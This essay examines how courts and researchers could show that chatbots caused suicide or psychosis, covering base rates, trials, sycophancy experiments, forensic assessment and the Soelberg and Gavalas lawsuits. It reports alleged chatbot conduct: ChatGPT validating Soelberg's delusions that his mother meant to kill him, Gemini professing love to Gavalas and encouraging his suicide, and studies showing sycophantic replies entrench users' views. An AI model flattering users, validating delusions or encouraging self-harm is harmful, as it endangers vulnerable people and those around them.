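Even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, far more of its users would die by suicide each year worldwide than the 9,500 or so in the US. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If they died by suicide at a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, an assumption close to common estimates for the whole world, the expected number of deaths would be:

1,200,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000 a year

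That is nearly 300 a day. Many of these people would have used it shortly before they died, and some would have written to it about suicide simply because they already wrote to it about other parts of their lives. The real number could be quite different, since OpenAI's users are not a random sample of the world's population and suicide rates vary greatly with age, sex and country.

By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide rate by 1 per cent, it would cause or prevent about 1,080 deaths a year. Either effect would be serious, but nobody could see it in national statistics.

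In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates that, in a given week, 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent showed explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that the first two groups came to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

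These figures measure how many people may need help. They include people who were suicidal long before they opened ChatGPT, people it made worse and people it talked out of acting. OpenAI published no comparable figure for non-users, or for the same people before they started using ChatGPT, so there is no baseline to compare these figures with.

The estimates are also sensitive to small errors in detection. Suppose that 0.10 per cent of users were planning suicide, and that OpenAI's system caught three quarters of them but wrongly flagged 0.075 per cent of everyone else. OpenAI would report 0.15 per cent, and half of the people flagged would not be planning suicide. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

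The estimates do matter for foreseeability, which is a different part of a lawsuit. A company that knows a million of its users may be suicidal in a given week can't easily argue that it couldn't have foreseen such conversations, at least after October 2025.

### Distress as a cause of chatbot use

If heavy chatbot users are more depressed than other people, chatbots may be making them depressed, or depressed people may be using chatbots more. The second possibility, reverse causation, is very plausible because people increasingly turn to chatbots when they feel bad. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients seeking psychotherapy in Germany, cites surveys in which roughly 25 to 50 per cent of respondents used chatbots for their mental health.

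An example shows how misleading this can be. Imagine a population of 10 million, of whom 1 million have depression. The suicide rate is 60 per 100,000 a year among the depressed people and 5 per 100,000 among everyone else. Suppose 30 per cent of the depressed people and 10 per cent of the others become heavy chatbot users, and that the chatbot has no effect.

| Group | People with depression | People without depression | Suicides in a year | Rate per 100,000 |
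|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 300,000 | 900,000 | 225 | 18.8 |
| Everyone else | 700,000 | 8,100,000 | 825 | 9.4 |

The heavy users die by suicide at twice the rate of everyone else. Some courts treat this relative risk of 2 as an important threshold when deciding whether an exposure harmed a particular person. Here the doubling comes entirely from who chose to use the chatbot. Researchers could remove the false effect by comparing depressed users only with depressed non-users, but they would need to know who was depressed before the heavy use began. They would also have to do the same for loneliness, insomnia, unemployment and anything else that makes both suicide and late-night chatting more likely.

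Following people over time helps to establish which came first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and then surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used the app more intensively at the start did not have significantly lower well-being later, once the researchers accounted for their earlier well-being and current use. People who kept up intensive use were slightly worse off. One path ran through less time with other people in person, and its size was about −0.02 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people typically differ from one another, so this is a tiny difference.)

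Zhang and colleagues measured current chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so their results would also fit people who lost touch with friends, felt worse and, as a result, spent more evenings on Character.AI. 63 per cent of the original participants did not complete the follow-up. The study would understate the harm if those who dropped out were doing especially badly, and it could miss people who stopped using the app because they were happier.

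Self-reported answers add another difficulty. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) partly avoided this in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* by using automatic classifiers to analyse more than 3 million conversations, as well as surveying 4,076 users. The joint project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab focused on ChatGPT's voice mode and compared a random group of its users with "power users", who on at least one day had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages.

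Most people used ChatGPT for fairly neutral or practical purposes. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence. However, the two groups surveyed gave broadly similar answers, and only a minority in either saw ChatGPT as a friend. The respondents were probably not typical of voice mode users, because they had chosen to answer a pop-up on the ChatGPT website and voice mode was at first available only on phones. The concentration of emotional use in a small group matters more for the lawsuits than the averages do, because that group presumably includes most of the people at risk.

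Choosing a chatbot can also change how well it works. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) compares people who got the partner they wanted with people who did not. Of 487 participants in one analysis, 332 chose to talk to an AI, and 149 of those ended up talking to a human. If AI support mainly helps people who want it, as the paper's title suggests, surveys of voluntary users will make chatbots look more helpful than they are for the average person. Trials that assign people to a chatbot would understate the benefit to those who choose one, because they include many people who would never have used one for support.

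### Trials of everyday chatbot use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which was part of the same collaboration between OpenAI and MIT. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a way of chatting (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

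The differences between the groups were small and did not consistently show that more human-like chatbots were worse. People using the expressive voice were slightly less lonely than those using text (a coefficient of −0.03, after accounting for time spent) and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.11). People who discussed personal topics became a little lonelier than those with a free choice of topic (0.03) but less dependent (−0.06).

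News coverage of this study tends to focus on how long people used ChatGPT. Those who spent more time with it each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after Fang and colleagues accounted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so this finding is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial, and causation could run the other way. A lawyer who cited it as "a randomised trial showing that heavy use causes loneliness" would be wrong. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

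A larger experiment came closer to testing the behaviour the plaintiffs complain about. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions whose replies ranged from cold and formal to warm and encouraging of a relationship. They assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version, to talk with every weekday for four weeks.

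The warmer versions made people more attached. On scales from 0 to 100, sadness at the end of a conversation was 6.0 points higher than with the colder versions, and the wish for future AI companionship was 5.8 points higher. Moderately warm models had the greatest effect, while the warmest put some people off. The researchers estimate that typical models released in 2025 were fairly close to the level of warmth with the greatest effect. Because people were assigned to versions at random, the results support the plaintiffs' claim that a chatbot's manner can produce attachment.

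Attachment didn't lead to worse mental health over the four weeks. The warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being (95 per cent interval −0.05 to 0.05). People who discussed emotional matters did slightly worse than those who discussed politics (−0.06). That may be because the political conversations helped people, since participants who had emotional conversations every weekday ended up about as well as a separate group who had talked to the AI only once.

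Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the AI more as time went on while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency. To express how much more common it was with the warm models, they used the number needed to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people who got a warm model instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. For people who got both a warm model and emotional topics, the number was 11. The pattern is a change in questionnaire answers, and nobody diagnosed these people with an addiction, so the result is less striking than it would be for a serious illness.

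Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took the opposite approach and removed the chatbot. They recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US who agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, then blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks for some participants and one day for the rest. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. Two weeks after the ban ended, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

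Most participants had been using ChatGPT for practical tasks, and some described asking friends or colleagues for help after giving it up. This suggests that even a well-behaved assistant can make people a little lonelier by giving them less reason to talk to others. The finding is little help in showing that sycophancy or conversations about suicide cause harm. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and some may have made an extra effort to go out. The study found no significant effect on their emotional state or wider well-being.

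These averages cannot rule out a rare, severe harm. If a chatbot worsened the mental health of 1 user in 1,000 by two standard deviations and had no effect on the rest, the average would change by 0.002 standard deviations, far too little for any of these trials to detect. The trials also lasted only weeks, and the British researchers monitored their participants throughout. At a rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, one would expect about 0.016 suicides among 2,028 people over four weeks, so a researcher would have to run the trial more than 60 times to expect a single death.

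### Experiments on sycophantic advice

The trials above varied a chatbot's voice, topic, warmth or availability. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues varied whether the chatbot told people they were right. Their experiments are the most direct evidence that sycophancy changes what users believe.

In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which most commenters on an internet forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends, both on seven-point scales.

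| Experiment | People | Increase in feeling "in the right" | Fall in willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral wording | 804 | 2.07 points | 1.34 points |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled AI or human | 801 | 1.55 points | 1.04 points |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | 1.03 points | 0.49 points |

The effect was smaller for real disputes than for imagined ones, but one point on a seven-point scale is still a large effect for one short conversation. The 95 per cent interval for the live chat runs from 0.81 to 1.26 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. A friendly tone made no significant difference to these judgements. Neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI, so a warning label might do little to reduce the effect.

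In their 2025 preprint of the first and third experiments, Cheng and colleagues reported that people also rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher for quality. Users would have to rate flattery higher in this way for training on their approval to favour it.

An expert for the plaintiffs could use these results to support one step in the causal argument, that unwarranted agreement makes people surer of a doubtful belief. The other steps are much less certain. The participants were ordinary adults, and the researchers chose fairly low-stakes conflicts for the live chats to avoid distressing them. Becoming surer that you needn't apologise to your sister is different from developing a delusion. The experiments also measured intentions immediately after one conversation, so they can't show whether anyone failed to apologise or whether the effect lasted until the next day.

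It would be unethical to have a chatbot validate the delusions of people with psychosis to see whether this harms them. Researchers could ethically give such patients either an ordinary chatbot with the usual safeguards or one with extra protection against reinforcing delusions. If the patients with the extra protection did better, that would be good evidence that the ordinary replies were doing harm, or at least failing to prevent it.

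### Evidence of benefit

The most prominent trial of a therapeutic chatbot is *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and several colleagues. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent for depression, 31 per cent for anxiety and 19 per cent for eating disorder concerns, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

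These are changes among the people who used Therabot, some of whom would have improved anyway, because people tend to join such trials when they are feeling particularly bad. The fair measure is how much more they improved than people on the waiting list. Even that comparison can overstate the benefit, since people who expect treatment soon may put off looking for help elsewhere. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) is not generally favourable to therapy chatbots, but it calls this the most rigorous trial to date and describes the reduction in symptoms as significant.

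Reviews that combine many trials find smaller effects. The same paper cites an analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 people, in which chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19 in the short term, but had no substantial effect three months later. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* combines ten studies with 1,301 people and finds an effect of 0.40 standard deviations on depression but practically none on anxiety.

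Many of these chatbots were older ones that, unlike ChatGPT, follow fixed rules or choose from replies written in advance, so they can't invent an encouraging answer to a delusion. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials in adolescents and young adults, finds an overall reduction in depression of 0.43 standard deviations. The effect may be large for chatbots that generate their own text, but that estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant. Researchers also seem to have been less likely to publish disappointing results, although correcting for this barely changed the overall figure.

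Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) made a comparison more relevant to the lawsuits in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. But with about 60 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of around half a standard deviation or more, which is larger than most of the effects in the reviews.

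There is also evidence that companion chatbots make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Texting another person every day worked better. In a six-week study of college students, a wellness companion improved well-being compared with not having the app. This is apparently the trial of Flourish in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), the app that used no manipulative replies in the audit of goodbyes. These results may be consistent with the deactivation trial, because a chatbot could cheer someone up on a lonely evening and, over several months, also make them less likely to call a friend.

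*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, which proposes a research programme, notes that a small proportion of users have reported that an AI companion prevented a suicide attempt. They may be right, but they can't know what they would have done without the companion. Bereaved parents can't know what their child would have done without a chatbot either, so it would be inconsistent to accept one kind of account as proof and dismiss the other.

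Evidence of benefit is relevant to whether a design was reasonable, but it does not disprove general causation. A medicine can help most patients and seriously harm a few. In 2004 the US drug regulator decided that antidepressants, though prescribed for depression, needed a prominent warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. It had combined 24 short trials with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4 per cent of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 per cent on placebo, and no patient in the trials died by suicide. Chatbot researchers could pool their results similarly if every trial recorded suicidal thoughts in the same way.

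### Why a trial can't settle suicide

For suicide itself, the numbers are against any ordinary trial. Suppose researchers wanted to find out whether a chatbot raises the suicide rate from 10 to 15 per 100,000 a year. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, written as 0.0001 and 0.00015. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to the usual 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which is called its power. The trial would need about 784,000 people in each group, nearly 1.6 million altogether, for a full year. The researchers would expect about 78 suicides in one group and 118 in the other.

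A smaller effect, a higher-risk group or a more common outcome changes the answer a great deal. The rates below are illustrations.

| Outcome | Rate without the exposure | Rate with it | People in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 10 per 100,000 | 15 per 100,000 | 784,000 |
| Suicide, with a smaller effect | 10 per 100,000 | 11 per 100,000 | 16.5 million |
| Suicide in a very high-risk group | 500 per 100,000 | 750 per 100,000 | 15,600 |
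| Suicide attempts | 1 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 7,700 |

In practice the trial would have to be larger, because participants don't always do as researchers ask. If half of the group without a chatbot used one anyway, the group's suicide rate would rise to 12.5 per 100,000, and the researchers would need about 3.4 million people in each group to detect the smaller difference. A trial in a high-risk group could be much smaller, but no ethics committee should let researchers expose suicidal patients to a chatbot they suspect of encouraging suicide.

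A developer could reach the required sample size more easily than a university. OpenAI would need only about 0.13 per cent of its weekly users to fill both groups, and it already tests new models on small groups before release. It could give a promising safeguard to a random half of users first and compare the two halves, without exposing anyone to a design it believed was worse than the current one. To find out who had died, it would still need to match accounts with official death records, and many users would understandably object.

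### What could stand in for a trial

Courts do not require a randomised trial to establish general causation. Researchers showed that smoking causes lung cancer without one, relying on many studies in which smokers developed the disease at around ten times the rate of non-smokers or more. It was very hard to think of another difference between the groups that could explain so large a gap. If heavy users of a chatbot died by suicide at ten times the rate of similar people, that would be persuasive too. Twice the rate would be much less persuasive, because depression alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

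One alternative is to study a sudden change that users did not choose, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o or a law that bars children from companion chatbots. Researchers can't simply compare the suicide rate before and after, because it changes for other reasons. In the US it rose by 37 per cent from 2000 to 2018 and has stayed near record levels, according to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026). They need a similar group that the change did not affect. If a law applied only to under-18s, for instance, they could compare 16- and 17-year-olds with 18- and 19-year-olds:

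effect = (change in the younger group) − (change in the older group)

Suppose monthly hospital visits for self-harm fell from 40 to 37 per 100,000 in the younger group, and from 38 to 37 in the older one. The estimated effect would be the difference between these changes, a fall of 2 visits per 100,000. This estimate is right only if the two groups' rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can partly check this by seeing whether the rates moved together in earlier years.

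Even so, suicides would probably be too rare to show an effect. If 1,000 people in an age group of 10 million would normally die by suicide each year, and 5 per cent of the group used a chatbot that raised their risk by half, the chatbot would cause about 25 extra deaths a year. Chance alone typically moves a total of 1,000 up or down by about 32. Teenagers who lied about their age or moved to another app would make the difference even smaller. Hospital visits and calls to crisis lines are more common, so they would be better outcomes to study first.

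Taking away a chatbot may also cause distress. In the British trial, people became sadder about conversations ending as they approached the last week, and 44 per cent chose to say goodbye to the AI when the study finished. If suicidal thoughts rose after a company withdrew a model, the model might have been protecting people, or it might have made them so attached that losing it hurt. A short-term rise followed by a lasting fall would fit the second explanation better, so researchers would need to follow people for months.

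The deactivation trial is a small version of this idea, since it took AI away from randomly chosen people, but it measured loneliness rather than suicidal behaviour. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* still lists studies that follow young users over time as a research priority. It recommends measuring use in detail and recording whether people get treatment, because a chatbot could also do harm by delaying professional help.

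A case-control study would need far fewer people than a trial. It starts with people who have died by suicide and compares their earlier chatbot use with that of similar people who are still alive. If 20 per cent of the living group had been heavy users, and heavy use raised the odds of suicide by half, about 530 people in each group would give 80 per cent power. The researchers would have to match the groups closely for earlier mental illness, because otherwise they would mostly be measuring how much distressed people use chatbots. They could also compare chatbot use in the last week of each person's life with use in an earlier month. This would remove differences between people, but it would not rule out that despair and chatbot use had increased at the same time.

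With complete logs, the researchers could examine the chatbot's replies as well as hours of use. They could test whether, among people who had told a chatbot they were suicidal, those who later died had received encouragement more often and crisis referrals less often. That test would be much closer to the plaintiffs' claim than any comparison of users with non-users. Developers have the conversations and public authorities have the death records, so the study would need both to agree to share their data, or someone with the power to compel them.

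## Showing that the chatbot harmed a particular person

Even a perfect study of chatbot users would give only a rate, but a jury has to decide what happened to one person. This question is called specific causation, and the main witnesses on it are forensic psychiatrists and psychologists, who assess people for the courts. In the interview *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*, Frances, Pierre and Simpson (2026) expect these experts to have little trouble describing a plaintiff's symptoms or making a diagnosis, but more trouble linking an illness to a chatbot, because there is so little good research. They think the two sides' experts will argue about that link case by case. Frances is an outspoken critic of the AI companies, so he is not downplaying the plaintiffs' chances.

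### The assessment, step by step

The expert starts with the person's state before the heavy use began. Medical and pharmacy records show earlier diagnoses and prescriptions, school and work records show when grades or attendance slipped, and relatives can describe sleep, drinking and mood. Records made before anyone thought of suing deserve more weight than memories collected afterwards. Several families in these suits say the person had no history of mental illness, which can mean either that a doctor examined the person and found nothing or that the person never saw a doctor.

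Next, the expert tries to work out when the person became ill or got worse. A cause has to come before its effect, but the order is hard to check with psychosis, which often develops over months of poor sleep, withdrawal and odd ideas before anyone notices a delusion. Someone at that early stage may talk to a chatbot all night because he can't sleep and has stopped seeing his friends. His first obvious delusion would then appear after the heavy use, even though the illness began before it. For Adam Raine, who told ChatGPT he had been suicidal since he was about 11, the dispute would be about whether and when he got worse.

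To measure exposure, the expert needs the number of messages each day, the model version, whether the person typed or talked, and how many of the replies were harmful. Plotting these against the symptoms can help show which came first. If the person's sleep and work deteriorated before the chatbot use rose, the use looks more like a symptom than a cause. A week without the phone can also be informative, particularly if relatives noticed a difference before they knew about the chatbot.

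With the full log, the expert can compare the chatbot's replies with what the person later believed and did, and can find who first mentioned each important belief and in which message. Broad themes such as surveillance or a secret mission are weak evidence, since people had such delusions long before chatbots existed. An invented name or a street address is much stronger evidence if the chatbot introduced it and the person then acted on it. But this shows only where an idea came from, and the person might have been just as ill with a different one.

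The expert then weighs other causes, such as mental illness, drugs, starting or stopping a medication, bereavement, divorce, debt and isolation. Experts often work by elimination, which fails if the true cause isn't on the list, and psychiatrists don't understand suicide or psychosis well enough to be sure they have listed it. Several causes can also work together. A divorce might leave a man so lonely that he starts talking to a chatbot, which might then persuade him that his family has turned against him. In *Cooper v. Takeda* (2015), a case about a diabetes drug and bladder cancer, a California appeal court ruled that an expert does not have to exclude every other conceivable cause.

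The last step is to ask what would probably have happened if the chatbot had replied safely. Replaying the conversation with a safer model can show what the person would have read, but the expert still has to judge how that person would have reacted. The best evidence is how they responded to the safe replies they did get, or to friends who contradicted them. The answer also depends on when the safer replies would have started, because a month of them might have kept someone from becoming attached to a delusion, but a single one on the final night might have come too late.

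### Psychological autopsy

If the person has died, the expert has to reconstruct the person's state of mind from records and from interviews with people who knew them. This method, called psychological autopsy, dates from the late 1950s, when the Los Angeles coroner asked Edwin Shneidman, Norman Farberow and their colleagues to help decide whether ambiguous deaths were suicides or accidents. In the chatbot cases, both sides usually agree that the death was a suicide but dispute the reason for it, a much harder question than the one the method was designed to answer.

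Relatives who know how the person died tend to see warning signs in events they thought nothing of at the time. Grief can also distort their memories. Some parents blame themselves and remember every bad evening, while others need an explanation from outside the family. In a lawsuit, relatives may also stand to gain money. Even honest and careful parents may know little about a teenager who hid his distress from them. The interviewer also knows how the person died and may ask leading questions without meaning to.

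Retrospective diagnosis is particularly controversial. A 2003 review by Cavanagh and colleagues found that the typical psychological autopsy study identified a mental disorder in about 90 per cent of people who had died by suicide. Hjelmeland and colleagues argued in 2012 that these figures are unsound because nobody can reliably diagnose a dead person by interviewing relatives. If so, a developer's expert who finds undiagnosed depression may be reporting a product of the method rather than an illness the person had. If the method is reliable, however, most of the people in these lawsuits probably had a disorder, whether or not a doctor had noticed it.

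Experts can reduce some of these problems by interviewing teachers and colleagues as well as family, asking everyone the same questions, and doing the interviews before showing anybody the chat log. One expert could also date the person's decline from other records without seeing the log, while a second dated the harmful replies without seeing those records. If the two timelines matched, hindsight would be a less likely explanation for the match.

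The log is also a big advantage because it records what the person wrote at the time, but it isn't a complete record of his thoughts. Someone absorbed in a fictional romance may write what keeps the story going, then tell his sister something quite different an hour later.

### The probability of causation

If good population studies exist, an expert can use them to estimate the probability that an exposure harmed one person:

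probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

RR is the relative risk. If 100 of every 100,000 people develop a psychosis in a year, compared with 130 of every 100,000 similar people whose chatbots validate whatever they believe, the relative risk is 1.3 and 30 of the 130 cases are extra. Nobody can tell which 30, so the formula gives each of the 130 people a probability of 30/130, or 23 per cent, that their case is one of the extra ones. The probability is 50 per cent at a relative risk of 2, 67 per cent at 3 and 90 per cent at 10.

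A civil plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not, so some courts look for a relative risk above 2. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), the federal appeal court for California and other western states required families who blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk. But the court said in a footnote that plaintiffs could combine a smaller relative risk with other evidence about the individual. The same court would hear appeals in the federal suits over Soelberg and Gavalas.

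If the relative risk is 1.3, the odds that the chatbot caused the harm are 0.3 to 1. Suppose a particular pattern in a chat log is five times as common in cases the chatbot caused as in cases it did not. Finding that pattern would raise the odds to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent. But nobody has the data to estimate that factor of five, so an expert who gave such a number today would be guessing.

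The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have objected since the late 1980s that the formula can understate causation, because it counts only the extra cases. If 100 of 1,000 heavy users would have died by suicide within ten years without the chatbot, and 120 die with it, the relative risk is 1.2 and the formula gives 17 per cent. But if the chatbot also brought forward the deaths of 60 of the original 100 by several years, it would have harmed 80 of the 120 people who died, or 67 per cent, although the number of deaths after ten years would be the same.

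A chatbot's benefits can also hide its harm. If the chatbot prevented 20 of the 100 expected suicides but caused 20 others, the relative risk would be 1 and the formula would give zero, even though the chatbot had caused a fifth of the deaths.

The formula can also overstate causation, because distressed people use chatbots more and this alone can raise the relative risk. The result is an average, so a man who used ChatGPT for spreadsheets would get the same probability as one whose paranoia it had encouraged for months. These are mostly future problems, because nobody has yet reliably estimated the relative risk of suicide or psychosis among chatbot users. For now, plaintiffs have to rely on evidence about the individual.

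### Whether chatbots start psychosis or worsen it

A chatbot could start a psychosis, worsen an existing one, or supply the subject of delusions that the person would have had anyway. In 2025 Joseph Pierre, one of the psychiatrists in the interview, and his colleagues published a case that comes close to the first possibility. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which reassured her that she wasn't crazy. She was also taking a prescribed stimulant and had slept very little, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

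Her delusions went away after she was treated in hospital with antipsychotic drugs. They returned three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and continued to use chatbots heavily, so the relapse doesn't show how much the chatbot contributed. The case shows that someone with no history of psychosis can develop it during heavy chatbot use, but she might have become ill without the chatbot.

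Other clinical evidence fits chatbots worsening an illness better than causing one. The Danish researchers searched the records of people who were already psychiatric patients, and the doctors who reported the substance-induced mania did not think the chatbot was its main cause. The clearest published case linking a chatbot to a new psychosis involves bromide poisoning. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) described a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting out table salt, replaced it with sodium bromide for three months, and became paranoid. His doctors could measure the bromide in his blood, but there is no comparable test for the effect of a chatbot's flattery. They also never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so they could not confirm what it had told him.

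Frances and colleagues compare the dispute to the long argument over whether cannabis causes psychosis or people who are becoming psychotic use more cannabis. They expect a developer's first defence to be that the excessive use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. This defence will often be plausible, but it does not cover every allegation, since someone who turns to a chatbot because he is becoming ill can then get worse because of its replies.

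Even a chatbot that only supplied the subject of a delusion could do serious harm. Delusions have long featured the technology of the day, including radio waves and implanted chips, and the subject can determine who gets hurt. A man who believes that satellites are watching him is probably less dangerous to his mother than one who believes she is trying to kill him.

A pre-existing illness makes it very hard to argue that the chatbot was the only cause, but the chatbot may still have made an episode longer, more severe or more dangerous. Law360 reported that the Californian with bipolar disorder who sued OpenAI in July 2026 alleges that he shared his "intense delusions" with ChatGPT, so by his own account he was already delusional. California law lets a plaintiff recover damages for the worsening of an existing condition, though not for the condition itself.

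A long medical history can even help such a plaintiff, because the expert can compare the episode involving ChatGPT with earlier ones. If three earlier episodes had each lasted about three weeks without a suicide attempt, and this one lasted four months and ended in an attempt, something was probably different about it. The expert would then have to check whether the plaintiff had also stopped taking his medication.

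### The two suits over Stein-Erik Soelberg

The estates of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams, describe harm that is closer to the worsening of an existing illness than to the start of a new one. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, the bank representing Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT accepted "every seed" of her son's delusional thinking and built it into a universe that became his entire life. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, alleges that ChatGPT created and expanded a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe". OpenAI could use both phrases to argue that the delusions began with him.

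Lyons alleges that Soelberg talked to ChatGPT for hundreds of hours over several months. She says it told him that he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. She says it finally convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. An expert would want to find the first message in which Soelberg or ChatGPT described his mother as a threat. If Soelberg wrote it, his medical records and the people around him might show whether he had feared her before he used ChatGPT.

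Part of the conversation record is public because Soelberg posted it. Reporters found dozens of hours of social media content about his conversations with a ChatGPT persona he called "Bobby", according to Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*. But he chose what to post, and because he thought ChatGPT was exposing a conspiracy, he probably chose replies that agreed with him. The full log would show whether ChatGPT ever contradicted him and how he responded.

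OpenAI contests liability in the ChatGPT suits, but it responded to Lyons in March 2026 on procedural grounds, asking the federal court to dismiss or pause her case because the suit by Adams's estate was already under way in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April and, in his order, accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that the difference between the alleged harms was central to his decision.

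Seeborg reasoned that ChatGPT might have caused Adams's death by encouraging violence towards others without having caused Soelberg's by encouraging self-harm, or the reverse. Courthouse News also quotes him as saying that OpenAI may have known about one risk but not the other, which matters for the claim that it failed to warn users. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

The two estates can share evidence about Soelberg's earlier health and how much he used ChatGPT, but they need different evidence about its replies. For Adams's estate, the messages about her matter most, and the question is whether he would still have attacked her if ChatGPT had challenged his belief that she was dangerous. Soelberg's estate could rely on messages about his own death. It could also argue that he killed himself because he had killed his mother, in which case its claim would depend on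 the same evidence as the claim over her death. A jury could reasonably find that ChatGPT contributed to one death but not the other.

### Gavalas v. Google

Jonathan Gavalas, 36, ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief company in Florida. After he died, his father found his chat logs with Gemini, which filled 2,000 printed pages. *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal, draws on the transcripts, and the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* adds details from public records. *Man Takes His Life After Forming Romantic Relationship With AI, Lawsuit Alleges*, in the Daily Citizen, which is published by the Christian group Focus on the Family, relays more of the Journal's analysis. Together, the three articles give a timeline for 2025.

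| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January | His wife announces a divorce; he faces a domestic violence charge over an alleged altercation that night | Public records |
| A few months later | The couple stop paying their mortgage | Public records |
| August | He uses Gemini for shopping, travel and video games | Complaint |
| 12 August | He starts talking to Gemini by voice | Complaint |
| 13 August | Gemini gains a memory of past conversations | Complaint |
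| 15 August | He upgrades to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complaint |
| 25 August | Gemini reminds him that it is an AI without emotions | Chat log |
| 29 August | Gemini tells him that it returns his love | Chat log |
| Late September | He suddenly quits his job | His father |
| 29 September | He goes armed to a site near Miami airport to intercept a robot | Complaint |
| 1 October | He returns to the site to collect a medical mannequin | Complaint |
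| 2 October | Gemini encourages his suicide and also refers him to a hotline; he dies | Chat log |

His father says that Jonathan had no known mental health problems, though he was going through a rough patch with his wife. Public records suggest his situation was considerably worse, with divorce, a criminal charge and money trouble beginning about seven months before he used Gemini. These all raise the risk of suicide, but they don't explain nearly as well why he drove to Miami to find a robot body for his AI "wife". An expert would still need to know how much he was sleeping, whether he was taking any drugs, and whether psychosis ran in his family.

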